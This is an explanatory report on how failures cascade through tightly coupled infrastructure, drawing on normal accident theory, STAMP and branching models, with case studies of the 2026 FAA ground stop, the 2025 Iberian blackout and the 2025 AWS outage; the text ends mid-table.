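# AI in tightly coupled infrastructure: how failures spread, why emergent behaviour arises, and what robustness and testing are required

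## What are tight coupling and emergent behaviour?

A system is tightly coupled when its parts affect one another quickly, with little slack and few buffers or substitutes, so that trouble spreads before anyone can intervene. Emergent behaviour arises from the interaction of a system's parts and does not appear when any part is tested alone. Much of the theory behind both ideas comes from studies of accidents in nuclear plants, aircraft and spacecraft. It now applies to infrastructure because electric power, telecommunications, transport, financial markets and cloud computing depend on one another, and their operators have begun to hand some forecasting, scheduling and control to artificial intelligence (AI).

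Suppose a power station supplies electricity to a telephone exchange, and the exchange carries the messages that the grid's control centre sends to set the station's output. The two are interdependent infrastructure because each needs the other's service to work. If the exchange has eight hours of battery power, there is time to repair the station before the exchange fails, so the coupling in that direction is loose. The coupling is tight if the exchange has no batteries, because it then fails as soon as the station stops.

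### Perrow's theory of normal accidents

The American sociologist Charles Perrow's 1984 book *Normal Accidents* grew out of his analysis of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. His later encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, summarizes the book's theory using two variables, interactive complexity and coupling. A system has high interactive complexity when its parts can interact in unplanned ways that operators cannot readily see or understand. Typical signs are crowded equipment, connections that serve several functions, feedback loops, and instruments that show the state of the process only indirectly. Perrow calls systems without these features "linear". In a tightly coupled system, steps cannot be delayed or reordered, there is only one way to reach the goal, and the only buffers are those the designers built in. In a loosely coupled system, people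 can delay or reorder steps and improvise.

Perrow treats the two variables as separate, and his examples cover every combination. An assembly line is linear and loosely coupled, because a fault in the middle does not interact in strange ways with a fault near the end, and half-finished goods can wait. A dam is linear and tightly coupled, so engineers understand what has broken but cannot stop it from breaking other things. A university is complex and loosely coupled. Its parts constantly interact in unpredictable ways, but somebody can stand in for an absent teacher and a dean can retract a bad decision. A nuclear plant is complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow argued that serious accidents will happen there however careful people are.

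His argument starts from the fact that designs, equipment, procedures, operators and supplies can all fail. Builders add alarms, buffers and backups to guard against the failures they foresee. Sometimes, though, two or more small failures interact in a way that no designer or training course anticipated, getting past the safeguards and confusing the operators. Loose coupling would give the operators time to work out what was happening, but in a tightly coupled system the failures spread before they can. More care reduces the number of small failures but cannot eliminate them, and nobody can rehearse every combination. A plant with 1,000 parts has 499,500 possible pairs of failed parts and about 166 million possible triples. Each new safeguard adds parts and connections, which create more possible combinations.

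The Three Mile Island accident fits the pattern, with four failures occurring together. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Operators could easily have handled any one of them. Faced with all four, and with readings that were correct but misleading, they followed their training and made matters worse.

Perrow also argues that tight coupling and complexity require conflicting kinds of control. Tight coupling favours central command, because only the top of the organisation sees the whole process and there is no time to confer. But in a complex system, small faults can combine in odd ways that only the people at the equipment can make sense of, which favours leaving decisions to them. Perrow saw no way to have both without massive and costly redesign.

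In Perrow's theory, "normal" means inherent in the system, not frequent. He classes Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as avoidable accidents caused by large mistakes. When old software misread the date at the start of 2000, some cash machines, power plants and traffic lights failed, but the failures stayed isolated. Perrow concluded that his theory suits single, hard-wired systems, and that such systems may be only loosely coupled to one another. The episode is rather weak evidence that the coupling is loose, because organisations had made extensive repairs beforehand and were watching for trouble that night, as they would not be for an unexpected failure.

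### High reliability organisations

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, looked for organisations that should fail according to Perrow's theory but rarely did, and called them high reliability organisations. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) described flight operations on aircraft carriers, which they considered the most extreme and least stable activity their group had studied. The group also studied US air traffic control. Later work in this school identified habits these organisations share: they treat small anomalies as warnings, distrust simple explanations, watch current operations closely, prepare to recover from errors, and let the person who knows most decide in a crisis. On a carrier, for example, even the lowest-ranking sailor may abort a landing.

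These studies show that organisations can perform well under hazardous conditions for decades, but not that the habits caused this performance. The researchers chose organisations for their good safety records, and a fair test would also need organisations with the same habits and bad records. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later volume from the same tradition, acknowledges that the original research examined subunits that did not necessarily represent the whole organisation. *High Reliability Organizations in a Changing World* reports a gap between theory and practice in air traffic control, the school's own leading example.

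Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, add that the cases were unusually favourable. The people in them understood their technology almost completely, the technology changed slowly, and safety was either the purpose of the work or close to it. A carrier in peacetime can cancel flights in bad weather with few consequences. The slow pace of technological change seems to conflict with the Berkeley group's description of an unstable environment, but both can be true because the sea and the deck change by the hour while the machines and procedures barely change in a decade.

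The sailor's right to abort a landing also works because an aborted landing leaves the aircraft safe, in mostly empty sky. At a busy airport, a pilot who aborts a landing may fly towards an aircraft taking off on a crossing runway, and Leveson and colleagues mention such near misses. Similarly, an operator at the power station who disconnects the generator at the first sign of trouble protects it but cuts off the exchange. Local authority to stop is safe when stopping harms nobody else, which is seldom true in interdependent infrastructure.

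### Can anyone measure complexity and coupling?

Neither a decade without accidents nor a single bad accident can settle whether Perrow's theory is right, because he expects system accidents to be rare and most accidents are of the ordinary, preventable sort. Testing the theory therefore requires judging how complex and how tightly coupled a system is without looking at its accident record. Perrow admitted in a footnote to his book that he may have inferred the properties of some systems from a rough idea of how often they fail.

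Sammarco (2005), in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, reports Hopkins's (1999) complaint that the concepts in Perrow's theory are ill-defined and that it has no criteria for measuring them. Leveson and colleagues object that Perrow gives whole industries a single position although designs within an industry differ, and that he compares systems with quite different hazards. A bakery, for example, may be as complex as a refinery but doesn't carry the same risk of explosion. They add that nuclear weapons and airliners have very good safety records, although Perrow rates both as complex and tightly coupled. They also use refineries and chemical plants as a counterexample, treating them as part of manufacturing, which Perrow rates low. This objection is less fair, because Perrow lists chemical plants among the dangerous systems.

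Power grids can be hard to rate as tightly or loosely coupled. An article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2018) notes that substitution loosens a grid's coupling, because electricity from a dam works as well as electricity from coal when demand is low. But a sudden change in generation or load alters the frequency of the whole grid, so instruments in Albany, New York, can register a disturbance in Atlanta. A single coupling score hides the fact that the grid is loosely coupled with respect to fuel but very tightly coupled with respect to frequency.

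Wolf (2001), in *Operationalizing and Testing Normal Accident Theory in Petrochemical Plants and Refineries*, observed that few people had tried to test the theory with numbers. He modelled each refinery as a network of process units, pipes and control points, and used the number of states the plant could be in as an index of its complexity. According to Sammarco, refineries that combined high complexity with tight coupling had more accidental releases, fires and explosions. Wolf (2002), *Normal accident theory validated*, covered 70 US refineries from 1993 to 1997 and found a statistically significant link between the resources available to a refinery and its accidental releases of hazardous substances. Wolf suggested that tight coupling may come from budget decisions as well as from chemistry. The bakery objection does not apply to these results, because every plant in the samples handles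 similar hazards. The results support the claim that complexity and coupling raise the accident rate, but a comparison of rates cannot establish the stronger claim that some systems are bound to have accidents however well people run them.

Sammarco tried the same thing for computer systems. He drew a system's requirements as a graph, with variables as points and dependencies as arrows, and computed 15 measures on it. One measure, the number of independent paths, equals *e* − *n* + 2 for a connected graph with *e* arrows and *n* points. Four points in a chain have three arrows and score 1, and adding four more arrows raises the score to 5. Thirty-two people then used simpler and more complex versions of a simulated lighting control system. Five of the 15 measures correlated with how predictable, observable and usable people found it, and all three qualities fell as complexity rose. Designers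 can therefore measure some of what Perrow meant before a system is built, although the lighting simulation provides no data on accident rates.

### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks both schools wrongly assume that accidents start when a component fails. Her standard counterexample is the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft unfolded its legs during descent, the movement produced spurious signals, as engineers expected. The software treated the signals as a sign of landing, as its specification required, and shut down the engines, so the craft crashed. The legs, software and engines all met their requirements, but the designers had overlooked how the leg movement would affect the software.

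This is why Leveson and colleagues separate reliability from safety. Reliability is the probability that a component does what its specification requires over a given time and under given conditions. Safety is freedom from unacceptable losses, and it is a property of the whole system. An engineer can state the reliability of a valve on its own, but can't judge its safety without knowing what it connects to. Duplicating components improves reliability against random, independent breakdowns, but it doesn't protect against a faulty specification because the duplicates share it.

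In Leveson's theory, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Modeling and Processes), an accident is a failure to enforce a constraint on how parts behave together. The analyst writes down the constraints, finds who or what must enforce each one, and examines that controller's model of the process and where its information comes from. A constraint for the two imaginary plants might be that the control centre must always have some channel to the station. Suppose the exchange's batteries lasted eight hours when new but now last two, and the centre's operators still believe they last eight. The operators will plan for a repair in the afternoon and lose contact before it happens. The flaw is their wrong belief and the lack of feedback that would have corrected it.

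Leveson's group is more hopeful than Perrow because engineers choose much of the coupling in what they build. The group argues that air traffic control is safe because its designers loosened the coupling, with separate sectors, limited handovers and enough distance between aircraft for controllers to correct a mistake. Perrow likewise writes that separation rules and narrow routes decoupled the system somewhat. Both sides also accept that loosely coupled designs are usually less efficient. They therefore disagree less than it seems about whether accidents are inevitable, and much of the dispute is about how much efficiency society will give up for looser coupling.

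The control view does not by itself predict which systems will fail or how often, because after any accident an analyst can name a constraint that somebody failed to enforce. Leveson and colleagues list analyses of the Space Shuttle programme, missile defence and outpatient surgery, among others, but none compares accident rates with and without the method. An analyst who writes down constraints in advance must also still think of the dangerous interaction, which Perrow believes people cannot do for the most complex systems.

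### What counts as emergent

Leveson gives fire as an example of an emergent property. Fire needs a source of combustion, combustible material and oxygen, and none of them burns alone. For infrastructure, a useful way to identify emergent behaviour is to test each part by itself, against its own specification and with fixed inputs. Behaviour that appears only when the parts act on one another is emergent. The failure of the Mars Polar Lander was emergent by this test, and so is an ordinary traffic jam.

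Whether behaviour is emergent does not depend on whether observers expect it. Grid engineers expect frequency to shift across a whole network when a large generator stops, but the shift is still emergent because it belongs to the network and not to any one machine. A valve that sticks because of a casting defect may surprise everyone in the plant, but the failure is not emergent, because a bench test of that valve would have found the defect. Emergent behaviour also need not be harmful, since safety is itself an emergent property in Leveson's sense.

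Machine learning researchers use "emergent" in a different sense. They call an ability emergent when smaller AI models lack it and larger ones have it, often with an apparently sudden jump in between. Testing a single large model can reveal such an ability. Emergence in the systems sense requires at least two interacting parts, but it can occur between components that have not changed in years, and a power grid could show it without any AI.

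### How infrastructures depend on one another

Perrow's variables describe a system's internal properties. For links between systems, the usual starting point is *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* (Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly, 2001), which distinguishes four kinds of interdependency. The station and the exchange can illustrate all four.

| Kind | What links the two | In the example |
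|---|---|---|
| Physical | One needs the material output of the other | The exchange runs on the station's electricity |
| Cyber | One needs information that the other carries | The station takes its orders over the exchange's lines |
| Geographic | One local event can affect both | Both stand on the same flood plain |
| Logical | Some other mechanism, often human decisions | A rumour of power cuts sends thousands of people to their telephones |

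Logical links are the easiest to miss because no map of cables or pipes shows them. The Center for Infrastructure Protection & Homeland Security (2016) notes that most analyses focus on physical and cyber links and give less attention to geographic ones, and it argues that logical links matter too. Technical complexity can also hide the other kinds. *System and Sector Interdependencies* cites an official commission's warning that interdependencies may go unrecognised until a major failure.

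Rinaldi and his co-authors also distinguish three ways in which a failure can involve several infrastructures. In a cascading failure, one disruption causes the next. The station stops, the exchange's batteries run down, and the exchange stops too. In an escalating failure, two disruptions begin independently and one makes the other worse. For example, a bearing breaks at the station while the exchange is out of service because of a software fault, and the repair takes a day instead of an hour because nobody can telephone the crew. In a common-cause (or common-mode) failure, a single event such as a flood stops both at once, and neither failure causes the other.

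All three failures look the same from outside, with no light and no telephone, but they need different remedies. Larger batteries help against the cascade but are useless if the flood reaches the battery room. A radio for the repair crew shortens the escalating failure, though it wouldn't have prevented either of the faults behind it.

### Robustness and resilience

Robustness is the ability to keep working acceptably under faults, unusual inputs and changed surroundings. Resilience is the ability to absorb a failure, limit it and recover. The exchange with eight hours of battery is robust against any power cut shorter than that. In a longer cut, resilience depends on whether staff have kept some capacity for emergency calls and whether the station can restart without telephoned instructions.

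Engineers can measure robustness by how large a disturbance the service withstands before it drops below an acceptable level. They can measure resilience by adding up the service lost over time. If *Q*(*t*) is the percentage of normal service at time *t*, the loss is the integral of 100 − *Q*(*t*) from the first drop to full recovery. A telephone exchange that falls to 40 per cent of normal service for five hours loses 300 percentage-point hours, while one that stops working entirely for two hours loses 200. The total outage is milder by this measure, but it could prevent people from calling an ambulance, so a serious assessment would give emergency calls more weight.

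Researchers disagree about how to achieve resilience. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel has proposed Safety-II, which its supporters present as the basis for resilient systems, in contrast to the "Safety-I" that he says engineers practise now. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) replies that Hollnagel's Safety-I bears little resemblance to what safety engineers do or have done for at least 70 years. Perrow thought that his own theory had neglected resilience. He had in mind workarounds that no engineer planned and that operators and even customers discover for themselves, such as a clerk driving a handwritten generation schedule to the power station while the exchange is down.

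## How does a local fault become a system-wide failure?

Between April 2025 and November 2026, a voltage disturbance blacked out Spain and Portugal, an empty address record disabled much of Amazon's cloud, and a technician installing one device in Arkansas triggered a halt to departures across the United States. No investigator has named AI as a cause of these failures, which show how faults spread through tightly coupled infrastructure even without AI.

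### The US ground stop of 13 November 2026

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) directs high-altitude traffic from 22 regional control centres. Radar data and radio calls reach the centres over a telecommunications network that a contractor, L3Harris, has operated since 2002. L3Harris is replacing the network's copper lines with optical fibre and installing devices that let the old equipment communicate with the new. On 21 October 2026, one of its technicians tried unsuccessfully to install such a device at a remote FAA radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas.

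The technician came back on Friday, 13 November. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* quotes the account of that day that Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, gave a House subcommittee on 1 December. A fault in the site's primary fibre line, which the technician did not know about, kept the device from configuring itself properly. He forced the installation through. The device then set off a flood of signals over a backup copper line, and the flood spread through the network to the control centres.

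The trouble began at about 3:30 pm Eastern time. According to FAA figures in MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*, the network was receiving 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, and its older equipment became unstable. A modern network could easily handle that rate, which is only 200 to 250 attempts a second. But according to The Korea Times' *US probes why a router installation sparked mass flight grounding* (2026), the routers that L3Harris was replacing dated from 2001, and the FAA said they should have been retired in 2006.

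L3Harris had replaced equipment at a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, about three weeks earlier, apparently without trouble. When the El Dorado device went live, the Amarillo device also began flooding the network, and in mid-November officials still could not explain why.

Controllers at 17 of the 22 centres began to report intermittent radar and radio signals, at times on both primary and backup lines. Staff at the Indianapolis centre noticed first, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two HPE Juniper network routers grounded all US flights on Friday*, and the FAA then had to search the whole country for the source. It ordered the ground stop at 3:54 pm. L3Harris eventually blocked traffic from El Dorado and Amarillo, the network stabilised, and departures resumed at 8:15 pm, 4 hours and 21 minutes after the order. Technicians also switched off a broadcasting function on about 60 similar devices.

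The broadcasting function may explain how one radio site could affect the whole country. A broadcast goes to many recipients, so it loads equipment across the network rather than only the equipment between one sender and one recipient, as an ordinary message does. Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, told senators that the data had also travelled in a loop. Network engineers call this combination a broadcast storm, in which devices keep forwarding copies of the same messages until they have no capacity for anything else. The description fits, but nobody has published the logs that would show whether messages looped, devices retried failed connections, or both.

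The network never failed completely, and controllers used the radio frequencies and radar feeds that still worked to land the roughly 3,500 aircraft already in the air. Most of the harm came from the ground stop. AP's *Trump administration blames ‘overloaded’ systems for ground stop* reported at least 827 diversions by early evening. Operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though not all because of the stop, and the total passed 18,000 over three days because aircraft and crews were in the wrong places.

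### The dispute over the cause

Bedford blamed a bad installation on a faulty line. A day later, Duffy said the router was sound and L3Harris had configured it wrongly, according to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*. In a statement reported in The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop*, L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, which a recent change from copper to fibre had made worse. It said it had asked the manufacturer for a software change.

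Juniper Networks, part of Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), makes the device. HPE replied that the device had done what L3Harris configured it to do. According to AVweb's *L3Harris Says It Has Identified Cause of Nationwide FAA Outage*, HPE's chief executive, Antonio Neri, said the device was not strictly a router and the job did not require its multicasting feature, which sends one message to many recipients. On 1 December HPE also told AP that it had received no request for a software change.

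These explanations can all be true, because a device can follow its settings exactly while those settings are wrong for the network and the old routers cannot cope with the result. The Mars Polar Lander crashed in a similar way, even though every part met its requirements. The difference matters mainly for the repair. If the settings were wrong, L3Harris can correct them, but if the two kinds of router are incompatible, the risk remains at other sites until somebody changes the software. Engineers could test this in a laboratory by connecting the same equipment to a faulty fibre line and a copper backup, then running it with multicasting on and off.

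According to myMotherLode's *FAA leader to face Congress*, officials said that L3Harris had installed the same kind of device at least 68 times without trouble and that the technician was experienced. That record is limited evidence of safety, because by the usual 95 per cent standard, 68 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 4 per cent. At that rate, converting the more than 3,600 routers L3Harris expects to convert would produce some 150 failures. The earlier installations are also weak evidence about this one if the flood could occur only with a broken fibre line and a copper backup at the same time.

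Access to the evidence that could settle the matter is in dispute. Duffy said that L3Harris had withheld its network logs, while the company said that FAA officials had begun reading them at its headquarters on 14 November. Bedford told reporters that the FAA had been unable to interview the technician, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue*. Sheldon Jacobson, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, suggested in Scripps News' *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic* that the differing explanations may be attempts to avoid liability. On 2 December Duffy asked his department's inspector general to investigate how L3Harris managed the network and to audit the FAA's oversight of the company. Bedford's account is therefore preliminary, although he had less reason than the two companies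 to blame a particular product.

Suspicion also fell on SMART, an AI tool, because the FAA had extended it to all 22 centres on 10 November, three days before the failure. SMART combines about 200 streams of data, such as weather and flight paths, to predict congestion. A team near Washington sends its recommendations to the FAA's command centre, which passes them to controllers for consideration. The FAA, the Transportation Department and the developer, Air Space Intelligence, said that SMART had no part in the ground stop, according to NewsChannel 5's *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system*. All three have an interest in saying so, but the repair supports them. The network recovered when L3Harris cut off two sites that had new communications devices, which would be odd if advice about flight routes had caused the flood.

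### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

The ground stop unfolded over hours, but the power system of Spain and Portugal collapsed in less than half a minute. The collapse involved voltage, which grid operators must keep within limits, as they do frequency. Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment and the network without doing useful work. Long, lightly loaded lines raise voltage by supplying reactive power, and many generators can lower it by absorbing that power.

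Power flows and voltages on the European grid began to swing around 12:03 that day, and again around 12:19. Spanish operators calmed the swings by reducing exports to France and connecting more lines inside Spain, among other steps. These steps also raised the voltage, according to the October 2025 factual report from the expert panel on the blackout convened by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators.

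Voltage climbed again shortly after 12:32. Over the next minute, small wind and solar plants producing 208 megawatts (MW) disconnected. Demand on the transmission grid rose by about 317 MW, perhaps because rooftop solar panels had switched themselves off and their owners were drawing power instead. The larger losses then came quickly:

| Time | Generation lost | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW | Granada |
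| 12:33:16 | 727 MW | Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | 928 MW | Several provinces |

Plants disconnect automatically when voltage gets too high, because high voltage can destroy insulation and electronics. The Granada plants had been absorbing reactive power, so their disconnection left more of it on the network. It also reduced the power flowing through the lines, which made the lines supply more reactive power. This raised the voltage at the remaining plants until the next ones reached their own limits, so each disconnection made others more likely.

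Losing so much generation also lowered the frequency. Automatic schemes responded by cutting off customers, which helps correct low frequency but tends to raise voltage further because the lines then carry less load. At about 12:33:21, protection devices opened the alternating-current lines to France because the peninsula's grid was no longer synchronised with the rest of Europe's. By 12:33:24, 27 seconds after the Granada loss, both national systems had collapsed. Portugal's operator restored its transmission grid shortly after midnight, and Spain's operator restored its own at about four in the morning.

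The panel's final report (2026) describes a combination of causes rather than a single one: oscillations, gaps in the control of voltage and reactive power, and rapid disconnections of generators. Blame is still disputed in Spain. The grid operator has accused power plants of failing to control voltage as the rules required, and the power companies have accused the operator of scheduling too few plants able to do it. The Spanish government's inquiry (June 2025) found fault with both, and concluded that some plants had disconnected before voltage reached the level at which they were allowed to. A plant that disconnects too early adds to the rise in voltage without having been in danger itself.

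### The AWS outage of 20 October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing from large groups of data centres, and many of its own services in Northern Virginia depend on a database called DynamoDB. Programs find DynamoDB through the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns a name into the network addresses of machines. Those machines change constantly, so Amazon automated updates to the DNS records. Amazon's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2025) describes the two programs involved, a Planner that regularly creates new lists of addresses and an Enactor that puts them into the DNS. Three copies of the Enactor run independently in separate zones so that the work continues if one fails.

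Two of these copies came into conflict on the night of 19 October, Pacific time:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force, and then ran into unusual delays.
2. The Planner kept producing newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. The slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main record and wrote its old plan over the new one. Its earlier check was now out of date.
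4. The second Enactor began its routine clean-up of very old plans and deleted the one that the slow Enactor had just put into use.

The deletion removed every address from the record and left the system in an inconsistent state. No Enactor could then apply another plan, so people had to repair it by hand. Neither copy had malfunctioned. The slow one had made the required check, and the fast one had deleted only a plan that was many generations old. The failure was emergent behaviour by the test in the previous section, because it needed both copies and an unlucky order of events.

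DynamoDB became unreachable to new connections at 11:48 pm. Engineers traced the problem to DNS at 12:38 am and restored the record at 2:25 am, 2 hours and 37 minutes after the outage began. But EC2, AWS's service for renting virtual servers, did not fully recover until 1:50 pm, more than 11 hours later.

The delay came from a backlog of work. A management program in EC2 holds a short-lived lease on each physical server and must renew it regularly, using DynamoDB. During the outage many leases ran out. When DynamoDB came back, the program tried to renew them all at once, but there were so many that renewals timed out before they finished. Each timeout put another attempt in the queue, and the program stopped making progress. This was a metastable failure, an overload that sustains itself after its original cause has ended. Amazon had no established procedure for it. At 4:14 am engineers began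 limiting incoming requests and restarting the program machine by machine, and by 5:28 am it again held leases on all the servers.

Customers could then start new virtual servers, but another backlog delayed the network settings those servers needed. Load balancers, which spread requests across servers, test each server and stop using any that fails. They rejected new servers that worked but were not yet connected, then accepted them again when the next test succeeded. This repeated switching overloaded the testing system, which then withdrew even more capacity. Engineers stopped this at 9:36 am by turning off the automatic withdrawal.

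Outsiders cannot check this account against Amazon's records, but it is fairly credible because the company admits to a design error and a missing procedure. Amazon disabled the Planner and Enactor worldwide while it fixed the flaw, and said it would limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove at once.

### Why backups and protection did not contain the failures

A backup helps only to the extent that it fails independently of what it replaces. Suppose two lines are each out of service 1 per cent of the time. If their failures are independent, both are out 0.01 per cent of the time. If one failure in ten affects both lines, both are out about 0.11 per cent of the time, or eleven times as often. At El Dorado, the backup line was working well enough to carry the flood, which is worse for the rest of the network than a dead line.

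Other failures in the same network had more ordinary causes. At Dallas in September 2025, two cut fibre cables disabled both the primary and secondary paths, and the FAA said that L3Harris had not ensured that the redundancies worked, according to CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop*. A year later, the contractor moved traffic for a Philadelphia facility to a backup fibre line after error messages on the main circuit, and a construction crew then severed the backup. Airlines delayed or cancelled about 9,500 flights that day, according to *US flight shutdown exposes deepening air traffic network crisis* (2026). The AWS case is stranger because the redundancy that protected Amazon against one kind of failure made another kind possible. A single Enactor would have had no other copy to conflict with.

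Protective disconnection spreads a failure when it removes something that the rest of the system needs. The Spanish plants removed voltage control when they disconnected, and the load balancers removed servers. The FAA's ground stop was also protective, but it mostly removed demand, because each aircraft held at its gate was one fewer for controllers to follow with unreliable radar and radio. Whether a disconnection removes demand or capacity can depend on which quantity needs correcting. In Spain, cutting off customers helped the frequency but made the voltage problem worse.

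Engineers cannot simply remove the protection, because a generator that stays connected through any voltage may burn out and be out of service for months instead of hours. Retrying is also a sensible response to a brief fault, and it usually hides the fault from users, but during an overload each retry adds work. In all these cases the right action depends on the condition of the whole system, but each device measures only local conditions.

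People had partial information too. Spanish operators could not observe most rooftop solar directly, which is why even the expert panel could not say for certain what the extra 317 MW was. Controllers in Indianapolis were hundreds of miles from the source of the trouble. Duffy told senators that L3Harris's technicians at El Dorado lacked adequate ways to monitor for problems, according to KSL's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed*. At Amazon, the missing address record also disabled some of the internal tools that engineers needed for the repair, and they did not regain the key ones until 1:15 am.

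In Leveson's theory, such gaps are flaws in a controller's model of the process, and one existed before work began on the equipment in Arkansas. The FAA generally does maintenance at its major facilities at night and at remote sites during the day. When a senator asked why the work at El Dorado was done on a busy Friday afternoon, Duffy said his department had thought of it as a very remote site with little or no effect on national airspace. That was a fair description of the site's radio traffic, but not of its connection to the network. The FAA has since said it will reconsider when it does such work.

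## When does a cascade stay small, and when does it take down the whole system?

Most infrastructure faults do not spread. Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2015), in *Obtaining Statistics of Cascading Line Outages Spreading in an Electric Transmission Network*, examined 14 years of records from a North American electricity utility and grouped 10,942 automatic transmission line outages into 6,687 cascades. Of these, 84 per cent ended with the first line or lines to fail. Three kinds of model help explain why a few cascades spread much further. A branching model counts the further failures that each failure causes, an interdependent-network model follows failures back and forth between two networks, and a metastable-failure model compares a system's workload with its capacity. Each model has a threshold, and a system can run close to it for years without obvious signs of trouble.

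### Counting the failures that each failure causes

In a branching model, each failure independently causes a random number of further failures, *r* on average. One initial failure leads on average to *r* failures in the next stage, *r*² in the stage after that, and so on. If *r* is below 1, the expected total, including the initial failure, is 1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1/(1 − *r*). The last two columns of the table are also based on the assumption that the number of further failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, a standard choice for counts of independent events.

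| Average further failures (*r*) | Expected total | Standard deviation of the total | Chance that nothing follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 61% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 10 | 45% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 87 | 39% |

Raising *r* from 0.8 to 0.95 quadruples the expected total but hardly changes how often a failure stays isolated. An operator who watched only ordinary days would have little warning that the grid had become more dangerous. The large standard deviation means that the average of 20 comes from many tiny cascades and a few very large ones. If *r* is above 1, the expected total grows without limit, and a cascade can continue until it runs out of components. Even then, it may die out by chance, as about 42 per cent of cascades do when *r* is 1.5.

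In *Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events*, Dobson and Carreras (2010) estimated *r* from ten years of a utility's records, which contained 8,864 line outages. They counted a new cascade after any gap of more than an hour, because operators usually finish responding within that time. Within a cascade, they counted a new stage after any gap of more than a minute, because fast automatic equipment has acted by then. 2,610 outages followed an earlier stage of the same cascade, so *r* averaged 0.29. Dobson and colleagues later obtained 0.28 from the 14-year records. The two sets of records may overlap, so the second figure may not be independent confirmation.

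A constant *r* of 0.29 cannot explain the long cascades in the same data. It would mean about 1.4 line outages in total for each initial one, which looks very safe. The 6,254 initial outages would then lead to about 0.03 outages in the tenth stage after the start, over the whole decade. The utility recorded 31 in that stage, and its longest cascade had 110 stages.

Ren and Dobson (2008) treated *r* as constant in an earlier analysis of a grid with about 200 lines, *Using Transmission Line Outage Data to Estimate Cascading Failure Propagation*. Dobson and Carreras instead estimated *r* separately for each stage. It rose from 0.18 to 0.38, 0.52 and 0.68 in successive stages, then levelled off at roughly 0.75, with a lot of noise. At 0.75, each new outage leads to an average of four outages, including itself. Dobson (2018), in *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric*, found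 the same tendency in the number of stages per cascade. Long cascades are rarer than short ones, but much more common than they would be if *r* were constant.

There are at least two possible reasons for the rise. Each outage may weaken the grid, for example by pushing more power onto the remaining lines, so that later outages do more damage. Or *r* may stay constant within each cascade but be higher on stormy days than on calm ones, so that most cascades that reach the later stages are storm cascades. Suppose that 95 per cent of initial outages happen on calm days, when *r* is 0.15, and 5 per cent in storms, when *r* is 0.75. The average across cascades would then rise from 0.18 to 0.28, 0.49, 0.67 and 0.73 over successive stages. That looks much like the real data, even though *r* doesn't rise within any cascade in the example. The difference matters to operators because interrupting a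 cascade early is especially valuable if outages weaken the grid, whereas if storms explain the rise, operators can already tell from the weather forecast when the danger is high.

A storm may also bring down several lines within an hour without any of them affecting the others. A method based only on timing counts this common-mode failure as a cascade. To check how much coincidence contributes, Dobson and colleagues gave the same outages random times, and *r* fell from 0.28 to 0.08, so the clustering is not just coincidence. But random times also scatter the outages that shared a storm, so the check cannot separate shared causes from failures that caused one another.

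Counting only line outages may make a grid look safer than it is. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages With Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) extends the model to line outages, lost load and isolated connection points, using cascades simulated on a standard test grid. The grid turned out to be closer to the threshold once the model included how each type of event affects the others.

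The same arithmetic applies to two connected infrastructures. Suppose each failure in a power grid causes on average 0.5 further power failures and 0.4 telephone failures, and each telephone failure causes 0.5 further telephone failures and 0.4 power failures. Each failure then causes 0.9 others on average, so the expected total from one initial failure is 10, including the first. Engineers who studied either network alone would count only the 0.5 and calculate a total of 2.

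### Failures that pass between two networks

A branching model leaves out which parts are connected to which. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models these connections in two networks with the same number of nodes, for example power stations in one and the computers that control them in the other. The links within each network are random, with an average of *k* per node. Each power station depends on one randomly chosen computer, which depends on it in return. A node works only while its partner works and it belongs to its network's giant component, the connected cluster that contains a sizeable share of all the nodes.

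The cascade begins when a random share of the power nodes fails, leaving a share *p*, and their communication partners fail with them. It then goes in rounds:

1. The damaged power network breaks into pieces. Nodes cut off from its giant component stop working, and so do their partners.
2. The communication network has now lost all those nodes. Because its links run differently, its break-up cuts off a different set of nodes, which stop along with their power partners.
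3. The power network breaks up further, and the rounds continue until neither network loses any more nodes.

A single random network keeps a giant component as long as *p* is above 1/*k*. Buldyrev and colleagues calculated that *p* must be above about 2.46/*k* for the coupled pair to keep one. With *k* = 4, the thresholds are 0.25 and about 0.61, so a single network can lose almost three quarters of its nodes and keep a small connected core, while the pair collapses completely after losing about 39 per cent.

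Their equations also give the damage after each round. The table shows the share of nodes still working in each network when *k* = 4, for one initial shock slightly milder than the threshold and one slightly worse.

| Round | 35% of nodes fail at first | 42% of nodes fail at first |
|---|---|---|
| Initial shock | 65% | 58% |
| 1 | 59% | 50% |
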